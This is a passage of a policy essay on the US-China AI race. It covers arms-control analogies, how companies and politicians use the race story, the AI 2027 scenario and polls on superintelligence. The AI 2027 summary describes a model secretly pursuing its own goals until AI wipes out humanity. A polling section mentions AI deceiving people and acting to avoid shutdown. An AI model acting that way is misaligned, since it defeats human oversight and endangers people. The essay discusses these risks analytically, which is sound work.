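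Any ban meant to be temporary also needs a test for when to lift it. Finke, writing about international agreements, expects companies with money at stake to work hard to pass it whether or not the danger has gone. A council of experts might be harder to satisfy with a technicality, but governments would be reluctant to let it overrule them.

The Act would bind only the United States, so opponents can argue that China would use the pause to catch up. In the game-theory models, pausing alone makes sense mainly for a country that fears catastrophe far more than defeat. But Chinese officials could more easily believe an American law than a president's private assurance, because they could read the law and watch American courts enforce it.

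### Whether this amounts to restraint

Rivals can talk and race at the same time. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and it was working by the end of August. The Soviet nuclear arsenal then grew roughly tenfold in a little over twenty years. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, which both sides wanted, but it didn't limit their weapons. The AI incident channel has the same aim and, at best, will probably have the same effect.

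The guardrails might do more, but nobody can yet check whether the two governments are following them. Finke points out that governments keep to an AI agreement with no means of enforcement mainly to protect their reputations. Even that incentive is weak if nobody can detect a violation. Finke argues that states accepted inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. Nothing Washington and Beijing announced in September or November provides for inspectors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has also warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

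China's conduct is no better evidence of restraint. Xi gave up little by calling for human control, since China is behind the United States and would gain from an American slowdown. His calls fit the warning that *Qiushi* published three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but they fit equally well with a desire for looser chip controls, which he also sought. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It could become a place to negotiate safety rules, but it can't settle a race between China and the United States unless both take part.

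There is still a reasonable case for optimism. Talks that had lapsed after 2024 resumed. The two governments agreed in principle in May, and within four months they had put a dialogue and an incident channel in writing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CCTV that Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over either. If both leaders would prefer a joint pause to winning alone, talks can help a great deal, because each mainly needs a reason to believe the other.

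The history of the hotline also offers some hope. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar order for AI at the UN Security Council in September, starting with a few limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways to verify them. Such a ban would be much harder to check than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, but governments would give up little by accepting it.

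Companies have so far done more than either government to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing their work, without any promise from China. Amodei acknowledged the danger that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the value both governments place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

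Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a joint text that defines an incident and repeats the military agreement. This would require so little of them that failing to publish one would be more informative than publishing it.

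## How politicians, companies and news media describe the race

American politicians have described AI as a race with China since about 2017, but they have used the description to defend nearly opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip exports so that China would not reach AGI first. Some of Trump's officials have argued for selling chips so that other countries come to depend on American technology. Companies have promoted both arguments, usually while asking the government for something.

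### Where the story came from

The most detailed history is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's summary in Transformer draws on congressional testimony, advertisements, company submissions and interviews with China specialists.

Hashim edits Transformer, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also supported RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and OpenAI, all of which appear in the article. Liu discloses these ties and criticises that network anyway. But the foundation's main concern is catastrophic risk, so its funding could also make Transformer more critical of companies that oppose AI regulation.

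Liu traces the fear to China's publication in 2017 of a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon paid The Atlantic to run an article comparing the contest to the space race. Also in 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

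Others used China to argue for very different things.

| Who | What they wanted | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | American companies would fall behind Chinese ones |
| Scale AI | More military use of AI | It was spending three times as much on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
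| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | It could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser limits on chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about what winning the race means. Anthropic describes a race to AGI, in which every chip sold to China helps a rival, while Nvidia describes a race for market share, in which every chip sold there is a gain. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and Nvidia loses sales whenever Washington tightens its export rules. Business interests therefore seem to explain which policy a company thinks the race calls for better than they explain whether it believes there is a race.

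The AGI version of the race was most influential under Biden. Liu traces it partly to officials who had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and partly to essays such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said that winning the race meant getting the world to run on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the same shift, from guarding the American advantage in chips to exporting American AI systems.

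### An argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Democrats have generally been more willing to regulate, but many also describe a race with China. In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

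China can be used to argue against regulating AI in two ways, by warning that regulation might let China win and that it might make America more like China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. One of them, Rijul Gupta of the company DeepMedia, urged senators not to copy Chinese rules.

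Abiri replies that a lead gained through deregulation would not last. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is a good argument against giving up permanent safeguards for a lead of a few months. But it won't persuade anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which a few months could matter a great deal. A frightened politician could also take the same figures as a reason to hurry.

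### The AI Action Plan and OpenAI's requests

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction, which The Hill quotes, says, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The officials who signed it wrote that the United States must win the AI race as it won the space race.

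The comparison is misleading because the race to the Moon had an endpoint everyone could see, while building an "ecosystem" of companies, customers and data centres has no such endpoint. By this definition, the United States could be winning even if China built the first superintelligence.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website lists 30 policies. None of the headings mentions AGI or superintelligence, and China appears in only one, which is about countering its influence in international bodies. Many of the other policies, such as training workers and building scientific datasets, would make sense even if China had no AI industry. The list also includes research on controlling AI and tests of the security risks of frontier models, but neither is a binding rule for companies. The plan is good evidence of how the administration wanted Americans to think about AI policy, but it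 is not good evidence that the administration was trying to build superintelligence first.

OpenAI had sent the White House its own proposals four months earlier, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (OpenAI, 2025). It named China, its government or its ruling party more than 30 times in 15 pages, and tied all five of its policy areas to the rivalry: state laws, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI.

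One way to judge such requests is to ask whether they would make sense without competition from China. OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, without clear evidence that the longer process protects data better. If that is right, the government should speed up approval whatever China does. The request about state laws is weaker. Companies would reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty, and OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. But OpenAI wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models for companies that joined a purely voluntary federal scheme, which could leave nobody with the power to impose requirements on their frontier models.

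OpenAI's copyright request relies most on the argument about competition with China. OpenAI wanted to keep training on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use the same material anyway, and that if American companies couldn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Chinese companies may well ignore American copyright, but the same reasoning would excuse American companies from almost any law that a rival doesn't follow. American companies could also pay for licences and keep training, and OpenAI did not explain why the cost would be enough to lose a race.

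The Action Plan included several of OpenAI's requests, such as less regulation, faster building permits, exports to allies and more government use of AI, though copyright is not among its headings. The overlap is poor evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan. NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, published 10,068 of them, and Trump had already ordered a policy of AI "dominance" in January. OpenAI quoted that order at the top of its letter, so it may have been asking for what the administration already wanted.

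The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support. That is surely right, but the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of favourable reactions, suggests that businesses didn't always need the story to support the plan. The head of the software company Box praised the mission to win the race, while the Business Roundtable praised infrastructure, permits and training without mentioning a race.

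### Why an interested party can still be right

AI companies that warn of a race with China may be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check the claim with others. Some of the other people who make it have less to gain financially. Liu cites an Axios report that Biden's senior officials brought up China repeatedly, in "every background conversation". They probably meant it, since they could speak without being named. But they were still talking to reporters, and some had come from the network of think tanks that Liu describes, so their view was not entirely independent. Neither administration has published intelligence that shows a Chinese government project to build superintelligence.

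Officials could also reach the same view without any such intelligence. If they can't tell what a rival is doing and think that coming second would be disastrous, they may prepare for a race as a precaution, even if nobody has lobbied for it. Such caution is ordinary in a security dilemma.

Self-interest also poorly explains some of what the story's promoters have done. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". But less than two months later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that Wang had joined Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks in warning against a government crash programme. Scale AI would have been an obvious candidate for contracts under such a programme.

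The Hill reported in 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race. One of the observers it quoted was from Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, so not all of them were disinterested.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replies, in a 2025 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. A race needs two sides, and he finds that the stronger forms of the story come almost entirely from the West. Abiri notes, however, that Chinese leaders also use the language of contest. In 2018, for example, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Both can be right, because Xi was talking about competing in AI and Ó hÉigeartaigh is mainly denying a dash for superintelligence. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI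 “race”?*, makes the milder objection that the word "race" obscures the differences between two strategies, one led by private investment and the other by state planning. The critics have a strong case when they ask for evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first, but a much weaker one if they suggest that it isn't competing.

### What newspapers emphasise

Newspapers repeat the race story, but they also print many warnings about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same searches but were mainly about something else, and served as a comparison.

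Piper and Pearman asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the moral of each article, a few keywords that summed it up, and whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative. The North American morals involved scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed unusually often, and progress, cooperation or competitiveness unusually rarely. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere.

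Much of the gap in caution seems to come from North American news being more negative in general. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions, but so were 41% of the North American comparison articles, compared with 15–25% elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared AI articles with the same tone, the gap in caution shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0, so tone statistically accounts for about two-thirds of it.

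More than a third of the caution may really be about AI, because removing the effect of tone also removes some genuine concern about AI. If a company's chatbot harms a child, for example, the article will be both negative and cautionary for the same reason. The comparison articles are also a problem, because the only question about tone that Piper and Pearman print asks how the article portrays AI, which is an odd thing to ask about an article on another subject. If they used it for those articles, the 41% does not measure general gloom very well.

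The Chinese sample consists of the *South China Morning Post*, from Hong Kong, and *China Daily*, a state newspaper aimed largely at foreigners, so it is also not evidence of what most people in China read about AI.

The study does not measure how often journalists describe a race with China. An article urging America to beat China for national security might count as cautionary, because "security" is one of the study's 13 cautionary keywords. Still, competitiveness rarely appears as a moral, which is a little evidence against the idea that American newspapers mostly repeat what AI companies tell Congress. The sample also ends in September 2024, before the Action Plan and most of the recent argument about superintelligence.

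### "AI 2027"

The best-known story about the race is *AI 2027*, which is openly fictional. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research. China responds in 2026 by pooling its chips at one enormous site and steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027. The US government then tightens security at the company and becomes closely involved in its work. By the autumn, OpenBrain's newest model is doing most of the research and secretly pursuing its own goals.

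When a whistleblower reveals the problem, a small committee of officials and company leaders must decide what to do. In one ending, the committee carries on because it fears China, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down, replaces the model with more transparent ones and eventually makes a deal with China, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote the AI 2027 scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, comments from more than 100 people, and separate forecasts of computing power and AI research. The resulting story is unusually detailed, but that doesn't make it likely. A story with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the last, has only about a 35% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered the scenario as one plausible path, and he already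 thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027 when it came out.

Vice President Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same fear leads to disaster in the story's first ending. Among scholars, Abiri cites the story to illustrate how a leaked model could wipe out a careful developer's advantage. This is a reasonable use of fiction as long as nobody treats it as evidence that the leak will happen.

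The most detailed criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. He showed that part of the forecasting model predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable today's AI systems were. The forecasters accepted some of his points and later built a new model.

The dated predictions in AI 2027 have been more accurate about technology than about China. Early in 2026, its authors estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as in the story. Progress has since caught up in at least one respect. In the story, AI doubles the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Cotra's reading of METR's findings implies a similar speed-up at Anthropic by October 2026, mostly because of AI. But there is no public sign that China has pooled its chips as it does in the story, and China's theft of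 an OpenBrain model isn't due until February 2027. The story also has no equivalent of the Pentagon blacklisting a leading AI company over its contract terms.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the calls for international limits on superintelligence.

### How a description could help cause a race

A false belief about a rival can become true if people act on it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By autumn 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still deployed about a thousand, and the Soviet Union overtook it at the end of the decade. Historians disagree about how much the American build-up caused the Soviet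 one, but it can't have made it easier for Soviet leaders to hold back. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI lobbying, where groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerate a foreign threat.

American officials could help cause a race to superintelligence by saying that China is already racing. They might restrict China's access to chips, spend more on American AI and reject limits that would slow American companies. Chinese officials who had been mainly interested in using AI in factories and hospitals might then start to wonder what the Americans expect to do with superintelligence. That could help those who want a national programme persuade the government to start one, which American officials would take as proof that they had been right.

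The most direct evidence that this has begun is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She told Liu that a Chinese participant had complained that its opening line, on the race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The complaint fits the expected mechanism, but it is one person's remark and doesn't establish that any Chinese official changed a policy.

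There is more evidence about chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), American restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and Chinese companies responded by building better software and models that need less computing power. Hass argues that Chinese policymakers now have more reason to want China to make all its own chips. Phenomenal World suspects that the controls encouraged innovation in China at least as much as they held it back. But these are effects of export controls, which might have hurt just as much if nobody had used the word "race". China had also started a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before talk of a race became common.

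Chinese rules on AI are a weaker clue. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service before release. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign ones, and Abiri sees this leniency as China's version of the Regulation Sacrifice. However, Beijing kept its security reviews and strict content controls, and Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer its motives from public statements.

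The two main plans that China has published since the Action Plan do not announce a race to superintelligence, so the prophecy of a race has not yet fulfilled itself in the most important respect. Talk of a race has not prevented diplomacy either. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By the autumn he was preparing an AI dialogue with Beijing. Talk of a race may still make such diplomacy harder than it needed to be, and The Cairo Review warns that treating AI as a contest with a single winner makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

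Describing AI as a race with China may have had more effect inside the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If one of them defeats a safety rule by arguing that it would help China, its American competitors don't have to follow the rule either, and each has to worry that the others will cut corners. That could speed them all up even if China did nothing. But the companies would compete for customers anyway, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced a slowdown in September.

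## What surveys find about fear of the race

Americans worry more about losing control of AI than about falling behind China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But the poll had people rate each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Opinions on military AI are also a separate question, since someone can want both AI in the armed forces and a ban on superintelligence.

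### Which military uses people accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

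| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying possible targets for air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

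In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the others, and rated the system that kills without human intervention lowest. But the United Kingdom was the only country where that system's average rating, 3.89, fell below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a "defense system", which probably raised the ratings. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more opposition.

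People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of its military use. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of military AI overall. They mainly opposed the autonomous lethal system.

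Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. Someone who rated the risks three points higher would be only about 0.3 points more supportive. Some of them may have reasoned, as governments do in a security dilemma, that if AI is dangerous and rivals are building it, their own army should have it too. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for arming with it. But people may instead think of AI as powerful in both good and bad ways, and the survey results fit either explanation.

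Most of what the Pentagon says it does with Maven, such as searching images and suggesting targets, falls within what people in this survey accepted. However, they answered before the war with Iran, the strike on the school at Minab and the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic. The six uses in the survey also leave out mass surveillance, which was half of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Superintelligence

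The Future of Life Institute published the best-known poll on superintelligence in October 2025, together with a statement calling for a prohibition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It asked about "Superhuman AI", which it described as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The headline result was that 64% opposed developing it, either until it was safe or at all.

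According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of survey respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. The 34% are less opposed to the AI companies than the headline suggests, because most companies would say they, too, want superintelligence only if it is safe. The companies would disagree with campaigners about how much proof is enough and who should judge it.

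The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed more than the poll showed when he said in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% included people who were unsure and roughly 11% who were content to leave development to normal business processes.

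Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those with high knowledge scores, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This is some evidence that the fear doesn't come from ignorance. However, respondents got credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people already afraid of AI would have found those questions easier.

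The figure of 64% is also easy to misquote because it appears in three different results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% in the same poll supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC said AI was developing too quickly. This result is probably the most reliable of the three, because NORC drew its 2,140 respondents from a panel it recruits by random sampling and had no campaign to support. But thinking that AI is developing too quickly is a much milder opinion than wanting to stop it.

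Other polls from September 2026 also found widespread concern. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which Bryson Gillette now defined as "smarter than humans at nearly everything". The firm had asked a different question of a different group in 2025, so this result doesn't show that opposition has fallen since then. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

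### What happens when the question mentions China

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States "to be the world's leader" in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30.

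A pollster could fairly report this result as a minority who consider leadership very important or as a 77% majority who consider it at least somewhat important. The title of RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests more public enthusiasm than Pew's 43% does.

Many Americans are also mistaken about who is ahead. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the best American models are months ahead. Many Americans who hear politicians warn that the country might fall behind therefore think it already has. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a similar and growing belief in countries allied with the United States.

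When a question doesn't mention China, respondents favor safety over innovation by a wide margin. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters on 15–16 September, asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76% and innovation 12%. But the question didn't suggest that prioritizing safety might have a downside.

People are more evenly divided when caution could mean falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in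 April wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The results may differ partly because "stricter rules" sounds less drastic than slowing down.

In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice about AI policy, before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. This gives a better measure of how much mentioning China matters than comparing separate polls, whose samples and other wording also differ. Support for policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits. A 14-point shift could decide a close vote in Congress, but it did not produce a majority for racing.

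Even this test may exaggerate the effect, since people who hear a warning and are then asked the same question again can guess what the pollster expects. A better design would randomly assign half the sample to a version that mentions China and half to one that doesn't. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points.

Small changes in wording can affect answers even when a question doesn't mention China. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an American poll that used a short and a more detailed version of a question about the pace of AI. In both, 72% wanted to slow down, but support for speeding up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the detailed one. The extra detail seems to have led some undecided people to favor speeding up, with no net loss of support for slowing down.

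Many people want both safety and a lead over China. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Since 64% opposed developing it, either for now or permanently, at least 23% must have given both answers. These answers can be consistent, because a person can think competition is a good reason to develop it and safety is a stronger reason not to.

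### What kind of rules people want

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries mostly agreed when asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

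Every proposal combines several features, which makes it harder to give the answer that sounds best. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They also preferred government control and international rules, but by only about a quarter of that margin. The preference for safety was therefore far weaker than the 76% to 12% in *Trump and AI* might suggest. However, some pairs presumably contained two proposals with the same aim, which would make the gap look smaller.

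The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace, but it did not appear in the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement matters most for a pause. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found American voters similarly divided, as 51% wanted their country to coordinate AI rules with others and 49% wanted it to act alone. An American president could therefore sign a treaty with China without defying public opinion, but could not count on the public to demand one.

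### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest well-known survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues drew on these figures when they chose the 15% risk in their race model. The median estimate in the survey was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one that asked specifically about people losing control of AI.

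Wording affected the researchers' forecasts even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when they asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. If rephrasing a question can shift experts' forecasts by 69 years, wording surely matters in polls of people who have barely thought about superintelligence.

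A more recent survey suggests that researchers are less willing than the public to stop. For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Although most of them put keeping risk acceptable ahead of pursuing AGI directly, 70% opposed the idea of halting AGI research until there was a way to control such systems fully. Researchers may understand the drawbacks of a halt better than the public does, but a halt could also harm their careers.

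In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. They answered before AI was doing a large share of the research at leading laboratories. Many have probably changed their minds since, so neither survey is a good guide to what researchers think in late 2026.

### Why petitions are not samples

In 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers were worried enough to call publicly for slower development, at some risk to their careers. We can't infer from this what share of AI workers agree with them. If 20,000 people could have signed, the signatories would be about 6.5% of them, and the rest might have disagreed, feared their employers or never seen the text. Pollsters also don't know the views of people who refuse to take part, but they at least choose whom to ask.

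The Future of Life Institute's poll also surveyed AI workers, and 52% of those in its sample supported unrestricted development. This group was probably small, and an even larger share of it supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have agreed with both. Neither the poll nor the petition shows whether AI workers want a race or a slowdown.

Open letters don't measure how common a view is, even when their signatories are famous or numerous. Five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which shows that opposition to superintelligence extends across politics. More than 33,700 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes them as experts, though anyone could sign.

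Signing a statement doesn't commit anyone to much, either. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more powerful models, and two years later OpenAI cited China in its campaign against state AI rules.

### Chinese opinion and the opinions of officials

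Both large international surveys included China. Chinese respondents were more supportive of military AI than Europeans and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. They strongly supported regulating AI, but their preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. That fits the government's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. It may also reflect the sample, since online panels tend to miss poorer and rural people, or some respondents' reluctance to disagree with official policy.

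Neither survey reports whether Chinese people fear superintelligence or would accept falling behind the United States to avoid it. To compare the two countries, researchers would have to ask people in both Politico's question about slowing down, naming the other country as the rival. If most people in both said they would slow down, either government would find it harder to blame the other's public for a race. But the Chinese government doesn't have to win elections, so Chinese opinion is a weaker guide to policy than American opinion.

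Polls of the public are also a poor substitute for surveys of the officials who would advise a president on whether to race. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. Officials probably resemble this group more than they resemble the average voter, and they have seen intelligence that voters haven't.

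The most useful survey would ask officials in both countries how likely they think it is that the rival is already trying to build superintelligence, how bad losing control would be compared with losing the race, and how sure they would have to be that the rival had paused before they paused too. The game-theory models depend on these beliefs. Officials might not answer honestly, particularly in China, and those in either country might exaggerate the threat to protect a budget. But even anonymous answers from a few dozen people who had worked on the AI dialogue would be more relevant to the risk of a race than another poll of a thousand voters.
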